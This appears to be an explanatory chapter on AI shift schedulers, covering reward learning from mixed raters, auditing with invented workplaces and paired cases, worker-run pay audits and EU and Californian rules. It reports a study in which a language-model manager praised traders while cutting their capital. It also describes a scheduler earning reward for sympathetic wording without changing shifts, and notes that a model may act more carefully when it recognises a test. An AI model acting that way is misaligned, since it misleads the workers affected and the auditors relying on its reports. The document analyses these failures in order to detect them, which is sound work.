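People have to judge some things that a program can't score, such as whether a message to Ana is respectful and whether $100 is a sensible figure for her burden. In the usual method, raters pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. The developer then trains the scheduler to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

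If the raters are managers, the scheduler will learn what managers like. A manager may prefer a short report that doesn't mention Ana's ten nights. Adding workers as raters doesn't solve the problem if the training data don't record who gave each rating.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. It gives the example of a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for poor students, so it learns to mention the grants less. This slightly helps most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

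They also prove that, with enough data and with comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs of answers, the standard method produces a reward model that ranks answers by the average share of comparisons each one wins. The Borda rule, which the food charity used in *WeBuildAI*, gives the same order, but nobody chose that rule for the reward model.

Suppose 60% of raters are managers, who rank Ana working every night first, a rotation second, and Ben working every night third. The other 40% are workers, who rank the rotation first, Ben every night second, and Ana every night third.

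| Schedule | Wins when raters compare all three | Wins when the data leave out Ben's schedule | Wins when managers pretend to like the rotation least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana every night | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Rotation | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Ben every night | 20% | – | 50% |

The rotation comes first when raters compare all three schedules. If the designer leaves Ben's schedule out, Ana's comes first, although nobody has changed their mind. The managers can get the same result by misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this is a general weakness of learning from mixed groups. The method also ignores how much each person cares. A schedule that Ben and Chloe mildly prefer wins two comparisons out of three, even if Ana would suffer badly under it.

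Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that raters disagree for a reason the data doesn't record. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected the conflict, and it became much less likely to favour harmful replies when it preferred answers that scored well even at the low end of their range.

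Because a scheduler's designer usually knows who the raters are, a simpler solution is to record whether each rater is a manager or a worker, train a separate reward model for each group, and combine the two with a weight that everyone can see. The ranges are still useful within a group, since parents and students may disagree about the same shift.

### Concern in words and in the schedule

Raters can see the scheduler's messages more easily than its effects over ten weekends. If they give five extra points to any reply that sounds caring, the scheduler can earn those points by writing "I know Saturday nights are hard for you" while still assigning Ana to every Saturday night. Moving her would lose sales and sending the message would not, so training would favour the message over a change to her shifts.

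One experiment supports checking allocations separately from words. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, simulated a trading firm in which a language model played every role. The founder told the manager how much pressure to put on two traders. The manager then wrote each trader a review and divided a fixed sum of capital between them. The manager's messages sounded milder than its decisions, though the experiment did not find it voicing false concern.

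When the founder's orders included consequences for poor performance, the average gap between the two traders' capital rose from 0.55 to 0.85, out of a total of 2. But only 0.3% of the manager's messages openly threatened to take a trader's capital away, so someone who searched the reviews for threats would have missed the change.

The evidence is limited because Zhang and colleagues used one model and a fixed list of phrases that missed at least three threats of dismissal. Much of the increase also came from one of the five levels of pressure. When a review was clearly positive or negative and the trader's capital also changed, the two usually matched, but in 66 of 224 cases the manager praised a trader while cutting that trader's capital.

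The training score should therefore not reward a caring tone. It can reward accurate messages, such as one telling Ana that the scheduler assumed nights were only moderately hard for her. The grader can also run the same case with her burden at $10 and then at $100, with the true figure in the record both times. At λ = 1, the night should move to Ben when her burden is $100. If the night stays with Ana and only the message becomes more sympathetic, the model has learned to talk about her burden without weighing it.

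### Protecting options instead of estimating burdens

All of this requires a figure for each worker's burden. Some researchers have proposed rewarding an AI agent for leaving other people able to pursue their own goals, even if it doesn't know what those goals are. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term to the agent's usual reward:

own reward + α × expected value to others of the situation the agent leaves behind.

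The "caring coefficient" α determines how much other people count. The agent calculates the expected value using a list of things others might want, with a probability for each.

In the shop, this version is the same as the weighted formula when α equals λ. Alamdari and colleagues also propose a cautious version based only on the worst case, like the maximin rule.

A third version penalises the agent for making others worse off than they were at the start, but gives no credit for making them better off. This makes sense for a robot that might break a vase, but if Ana already works every night, it would keep her there at any α. The scheduler would get no credit for moving her, and giving Ben the night would lose $40 in sales and incur a penalty for his $20 burden.

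The version that needs the least information counts the options other people still have afterwards. It can't help Ana when applied to a single weekend. Two of the three people have Saturday evening free no matter who works, so the count is always the same and the choice depends on the sales figures.

It becomes more useful over a longer period. Suppose the reward counts whether each worker has at least one free Saturday evening a month. Ana has none, and giving one of her four Saturdays to Ben would cost $40. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the coefficient, α, then works like a budget for keeping an option open. If the scheduler estimates a 50% chance that Ana would use the free evening, α has to be above $80 for the swap to be worthwhile, and Ana would still work the other three Saturdays.

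Giving people different coefficients can lead an agent to help one person at another's expense. In one example from that paper, an agent that cares ten times as much about Alice's garden as about its own reward builds a fence around it, and Bob has to walk further. If the shop gave Ana a coefficient of 10 and Ben a coefficient of 1, the scheduler would move her off the night even if she had no child. Her $10 burden would count as $100, more than Ben's $20 and the $40 of lost sales combined. It would be better to give everyone the same coefficient and correct the estimates of their burdens.

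An option-preserving reward also protects only the people whose options it counts. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user in a small grid shared with a bystander. Some assistants tried to infer the user's goal, while others tried to maximise the user's control over what happened next. The assistants reduced the bystander's control in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on their objective and abilities. The 96% figure came from assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place. The researchers compare this with a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms, leaving none for the rest of the team.

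Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the user's and the bystander's control together, with equal weights. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's control, the new one increased it in 52% and had no significant effect in the others. But the user did worse, and they note that there is no obvious way to choose the weights. So even if a scheduler counts options instead of burdens, the employer and workers still have to agree on a weight like λ.

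An explicit estimate of burden is better for deciding who works the night, because it can distinguish Ana from Ben and people can correct it. Options are more useful for choices where nobody has estimated a burden. If two schedules bring in the same sales and put the same expected burden on staff, the scheduler can choose the one that allows more swaps. It can also suggest teaching Ben to lock up, so the shop can manage without Ana if she needs a Saturday off.

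## Auditing the scheduler

A scheduler that did well in training may still fail on cases its designer never thought of. An auditor can look for such failures before the shop relies on the scheduler by running it on invented workplaces where every worker's burden is known. Once the scheduler is in use, the auditor can compare the schedules it issued with the ones it could have issued.

### Tests on invented workplaces

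The auditor can build test cases the way the designer built training cases, each with a record the scheduler can see and a hidden file of burdens. But someone other than the designer should write them and keep them secret, so that the scheduler can't do well just by having practised on them.

An auditor can measure how much burden the scheduler could have avoided for a given loss of sales. Suppose Ana has a child, and the scheduler gives her all 12 nights over 12 weekends. She bears the entire burden of $1,200. The auditor has the hidden file, so a program can search for the best schedules the shop could have used instead.

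| Sales the shop may lose | Lowest possible total burden | Lowest possible burden on the worst-off worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| 2% | $1,040 | $1,000 |
| 5% | $800 | $700 |
| 11% | $240 | $180 |

If the shop can accept losing 5% of its sales, Ben could have worked five of the nights, so $400 of the burden was avoidable. A one-weekend test would not have shown this, because moving even one night loses 10.8% of that weekend's sales. The simulation should therefore cover several months.

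The two figures in the last row come from different schedules, so the auditor should report both. Total burden is lowest when Ben works all 12 nights, but the worst-off worker does best when Ana works one night, Ben nine and Chloe two.

An audit should not blame the scheduler for everything it didn't know. When λ = 1 and there is a 30% chance that Ana has a child, a scheduler that never asks her does $12 worse per weekend than one that can read the hidden file. Asking would have cost $2, so if the scheduler was allowed to ask, it is responsible for only $10 of that loss.

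To test whether the scheduler asks a question when the answer is worth more than the $2 cost of asking, the auditor needs cases where it is and cases where it isn't, including some where no answer could change the schedule. Adding up the dollars lost is better than counting mistakes, because failing to ask a question worth $22 loses $20, while failing to ask one worth $3 loses only $1. A scheduler that asks everyone everything looks fairly good by this measure, since each useless question costs only $2. The auditor should therefore also report the number of questions per worker, because real people may stop answering if they are asked too many.

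The auditor can check the scheduler's reports by rerunning the optimisation. If the scheduler tells the manager that sparing Ana would lose $40, the rerun should give about $40. The auditor should count omissions, such as leaving out her ten nights in a row, separately from false statements, such as misstating the $40. The auditor should also test whether the scheduler hides its failures. For example, the auditor can delete Ana's request halfway through a run and see whether the scheduler admits losing it or tells her that it was considered.

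Ruling out rare false statements takes many tests. If a scheduler makes a false statement in 1% of its reports, there is a 5% chance that 300 reports will contain none. Finding none in 300 reports therefore gives reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1%, which for a weekly report means less than one false report every two years.

As in training, some of the invented workers should stay silent or exaggerate. Otherwise, the audit will overstate how well the scheduler will perform in a real shop. A language model may also behave more carefully if it recognises that the workplace is invented.

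### Finding the weight by experiment

An auditor can work out λ without seeing the formula. The method is to enter a burden for Ana in the visible record, raise it a little at a time, and note when the night moves to Ben. At that point the scheduler is indifferent between losing $40 of sales and sparing the extra burden, so

λ = 40 / (Ana's burden − Ben's burden).

Ben's burden is $20. If the scheduler moves the night shift from Ana to Ben when her burden reaches $60, λ is 1. If it moves the shift at $36, λ is 2.5, and if it does so only at $100, λ is 0.5. If Ana still has the shift at $1,000, λ is below about 0.04. By testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time, the auditor can narrow a $128 range to $1 in seven runs.

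A cap on lost sales can interfere with this test. With a 10% cap, Ana stays on the night no matter how high her burden is. The auditor should repeat the test with a smaller gap between her sales and Ben's, so that the cap no longer decides the result.

An optimisation program will switch at the same point every time, but a language model that makes the decision itself may switch at $50 in one run and $90 in the next, which would put λ between 0.6 and 1.3. The auditor should then report the range and treat a wide one as a finding, because it means that nobody has really set the weight.

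### Paired cases

The auditor can test for discrimination by giving the scheduler the same workplace twice with one irrelevant fact changed. For example, the worker is called Ana in one copy and Adam in the other, but has the same sales, the same child and the same burden in both.

Suppose only Ana gets the night in 10% of the pairs, and only Adam gets it in 5%. In the other 85%, both get it or neither does. The difference is 5 percentage points, and 15% of the pairs have different results. The usual standard is a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no bias and detects a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time. To meet it, the auditor needs roughly

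7.85 × share of pairs with different results / difference².

| Difference to detect | Pairs with different results | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 15% | 118 |
| 5 points | 15% | 471 |
| 5 points | 30% | 942 |
| 2 points | 15% | 2,944 |

Pairing greatly reduces the number of cases the auditor needs. If the auditor tested women and men in unrelated workplaces, and 35% of the women and 30% of the men got the night, detecting the difference would take about 2,750 cases. With pairs, it takes 942 cases, or 471 pairs.

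To read the result, the auditor compares the pairs that went against Ana with those that went against Adam. If there are 47 of the first and 24 of the second, the test statistic is

(47 − 24) / √(47 + 24) = 2.7,

which is above the 1.96 needed at the 5% level. A language model may give different answers to two identical copies, but such chance differences should go against Ana as often as against Adam. They make the test less sensitive without biasing it.

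These numbers hold only if the pairs are independent. If the auditor makes ten pairs from each workplace by changing small details, the scheduler may treat all ten alike. With a correlation of just 0.1 within each workplace, the auditor needs 1.9 times as many pairs, or nearly 900 instead of 471. Testing many traits also increases the number of pairs needed. An auditor who tests ten traits has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if the scheduler has no bias. A stricter threshold that prevents this requires about 800 pairs for each trait.

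The same method can test the wording of the employer's goal. One copy might tell the scheduler to "maximise sales" and the other to "make this critical weekend a success", with λ fixed at 1 in both. The burden on staff should be the same. This is worth checking because, in the experiment by Collins and colleagues, labels such as "high stakes" affected language models much more than people. Here the auditor compares dollars of burden instead of counting nights. If the difference within a pair typically varies by $40, detecting an average shift of $5 takes about 500 pairs.

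A scheduler can pass all of these tests and still be terrible for staff. A program that uses only sales data treats Ana exactly like Adam, and schedules both of them every night. The auditor therefore also needs pairs that differ in something relevant, such as a burden of $10 or $100, where the schedule ought to change. Swapping names also can't expose a rule that works against women indirectly, for example by giving part-time staff the worst shifts when most part-timers are women. The auditor has to look at real schedules to find that.

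### Checking real schedules

The auditor can rerun the program for each past month with a fairer rule, such as a limit on nights per person, and see how much the shop would have lost. The rerun should use only the forecasts and requests the scheduler had at the time, so that the audit doesn't count an unforeseen event, such as a rainy Saturday, as a scheduling mistake.

The comparison is weak because nobody has observed the alternative. If Ben has never worked a Saturday night, the $120 he would sell is a forecast. If he would really sell $150, sparing Ana would lose $10 instead of $40, and at λ = 1 the scheduler should give Ben the night once the chance that she has a child is above 22%, not 56%. If the scheduler never tries Ben, there will be no sales data to correct the forecast, and an auditor who reuses it will repeat the mistake. Giving Ben a few Saturday nights is the only sure way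 to find out how much he would sell, and it also gives Ana some Saturdays off.

The auditor can also look at what workers do about their schedules and compare groups, such as full-time and part-time staff, women and men, or people with and without caring duties. Staff should give the auditor these details in confidence, because the scheduler doesn't need most of them.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
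|---|---|---|
| Refused requests | A group whose requests the scheduler refuses more often | People who have stopped asking |
| Swaps | Shifts that people keep trading away | People like Ana, who have nothing their colleagues want, and trades made under pressure |
| Departures | A group that leaves more often after bad schedules | People who can't afford to leave |

Two groups can have equal refusal rates even if one has largely given up asking. Suppose a company refuses 20% of requests from both full-time and part-time staff, but full-timers make four requests a year each and part-timers make one. Part-timers may be content, or they may have learned that asking is pointless. The auditor should also compare requests per person, and ask a few of the people who never make requests why they don't.

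Departures are a strong but slow signal. To detect a gap as large as the one in the restaurant study, where departure rates were 5.10% and 2.61%, an auditor would need about 930 two-week periods per group, or 36 people per group for a year. A hospital can collect that much data, but a shop with three staff can't and will learn more by talking to them.

### Audits that workers have run

An audit doesn't require the employer's cooperation. In 2020 Shipt, an American grocery-delivery company owned by Target, was replacing its pay formula of $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value with one that it kept secret. Shipt said the new pay would better reflect the effort an order took, but some workers thought they were earning less.

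Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, describe a tool they built with labour organisers. Workers texted screenshots of their pay history to a chatbot, which read the figures and told them what they would have earned under the old formula. By October 2020 the tool had collected records of 5,684 orders from 201 workers. Removing inconsistent records and workers with fewer than ten orders left 5,271 orders from 140 workers. Pay for 3,119 of these didn't match the old formula, so the researchers treated them as paid under the new one and repriced each order.

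An audit of the new formula that reported only average pay would have shown a rise and missed the workers who lost money. The average worker earned 57 cents more per order, but about 41% of workers earned less. Half of those lost at least 10%, and the same people tended to lose week after week.

The result also went out of date quickly. According to Gizmodo, the share of workers earning less later rose to 60%. The researchers didn't know why, but they suspected that Shipt was gradually changing the formula. A scheduler that runs on a language model may also behave differently after the supplier updates the model, so the employer should rerun the same tests after each update.

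The Shipt sample was small relative to the company's workforce of about 200,000, and organisers recruited it through workers' forums, where people with complaints may be more common. Repricing also takes the orders as given, so the comparison wouldn't show whether the new system changed which orders it offered to whom.

Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation, gets records another way, through the legal right of people in Britain and the EU to obtain the data a company holds on them. It supplied the records for the study of 258 British Uber drivers by Binns and colleagues. Besides the fall in drivers' hourly pay, they found a gain for Uber that did not show in its average share of fares, which was unchanged. The amount Uber kept, before its other costs, for each hour a driver spent on a trip or on the way to one rose 38%, from £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 in 2023 and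 2024.

The study also shows how much such audits depend on what the company records. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, but nothing in them linked a payment to a particular trip, so the researchers had to match the two by time. For about a year from February 2022, the field that had held the passenger's fare no longer contained it, which left a gap in the figures for Uber's share.

Auditing a schedule this way would be harder than auditing pay. Shipt's workers could recalculate the pay for an order because they knew the old formula and all its inputs. Ana can't recompute the weekend schedule from her own data, because it also depends on Ben's and Chloe's sales and availability. But if the three pooled their shifts, requests and refusals, they could show who works the nights. They could also add ratings of how hard each shift was, which the employer's files don't contain.

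### What European platforms must disclose

The European Union's Platform Work Directive limits data collection, which affects what a scheduler may infer. It also gives workers and their representatives several rights that are useful in an audit.

| The platform must | How this helps an audit |
|---|---|
| Tell workers the main parameters of its automated decisions and their relative importance | Workers can compare the stated priorities with their schedules |
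| Give workers their data free of charge, or send it to someone they choose | Groups like Worker Info Exchange can pool it |
| Evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved | Somebody has to check for unequal treatment |
| Employ people with the authority to override the system, and protect them from dismissal for using it | A reviewer can put a bad schedule right |
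| Explain a decision on request, and answer a request for review within two weeks | A rider can find out why a shift went to someone else |
| Pay for an expert chosen by workers' representatives, within reason, if it has more than 250 workers in the country | Representatives can afford technical help when the platform plans to introduce or change a system |

Courts can also order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential evidence, in a dispute about these rights.

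A rider who asks on Thursday for a review of Saturday's shift may not get an answer until after working it, because the answer can take two weeks. The right to a review is more useful for challenging a pattern, such as ten late shifts in a row.

The duty to state "relative importance" comes closest to revealing λ. A platform that uses a weighted formula could comply by publishing the weight. But the Directive doesn't explicitly require a number, so a platform might write only that delivery times matter more than riders' preferences, which would be true at both λ = 0.9 and λ = 0.01. If the list of main parameters omits riders' preferences, riders can reasonably suspect that the weight is close to zero. And if a language model makes the decisions without a formula, the platform may not know the relative importance until it runs an experiment like the one with Ana's burden.

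Most of these rights do not yet apply in practice. All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing them into national law, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Haász (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and says about ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) wrote the day before the deadline, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft.

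A directive mainly binds governments, so riders in the other 23 countries generally can't enforce it against a platform until their own parliament acts. They still have older rights, including the right to their data, and regulators can act under existing law. Simet and Bacciarelli report that the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

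### Rules for ordinary employers

The Directive doesn't cover a shop that schedules its own staff, but the EU's AI Act may. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if an employer uses it to allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. If a European shop's scheduler gave Ana the night shift because of her past sales, it would probably be high-risk. A plain rotation wouldn't be, and a traditional optimisation program may not count as AI under the Act.

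The duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Once they apply, the company that makes the scheduler will have to document what the system optimises for and how much its parameters matter. That should include λ, but the document is for regulators. Employers will have to tell staff that they are using such a system, but not what the weight is.

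California is ahead on timing. Its privacy regulations cover automated decisions about the "allocation or assignment of work", and businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply (Akin Gump, *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision Making Technology*). A worker can then ask why the business uses the system, how its logic works, what it decided about them and whether a human was involved (Bass, Berry & Sims, *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*). An explanation of the logic might include λ, but unlike the Directive, that list doesn't mention the relative importance of each factor.

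The Californian rules have other gaps. They apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so an employer whose manager actually decides each schedule may fall outside them. Littler notes that they generally cover only businesses with annual revenue above $26.6 million or large volumes of personal data, which would leave out most small shops. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* also reports that employers needn't let workers opt out of the technology's use for work assignments if the system doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

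Lawmakers disagree about how much scrutiny scheduling software deserves. In 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill on automated management, partly because it would have required employers to notify workers about even the most harmless tools. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* gives basic scheduling software as an example. The EU classifies some of the same software as high-risk. The governor's objection is reasonable for a program that only checks for double bookings, but weaker for one that decides who works every Saturday night, since that decision can affect a worker's family as much as a disciplinary warning would.

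None of these rules expressly lets workers run test cases on the scheduler, although that would reveal the weight more reliably than a written explanation. A union could bargain for that access, or an employer could offer it. The shop could let Ana, Ben and Chloe enter invented names and burdens into a copy of the scheduler to see how bad a night has to be for one worker before the scheduler gives it to someone else.
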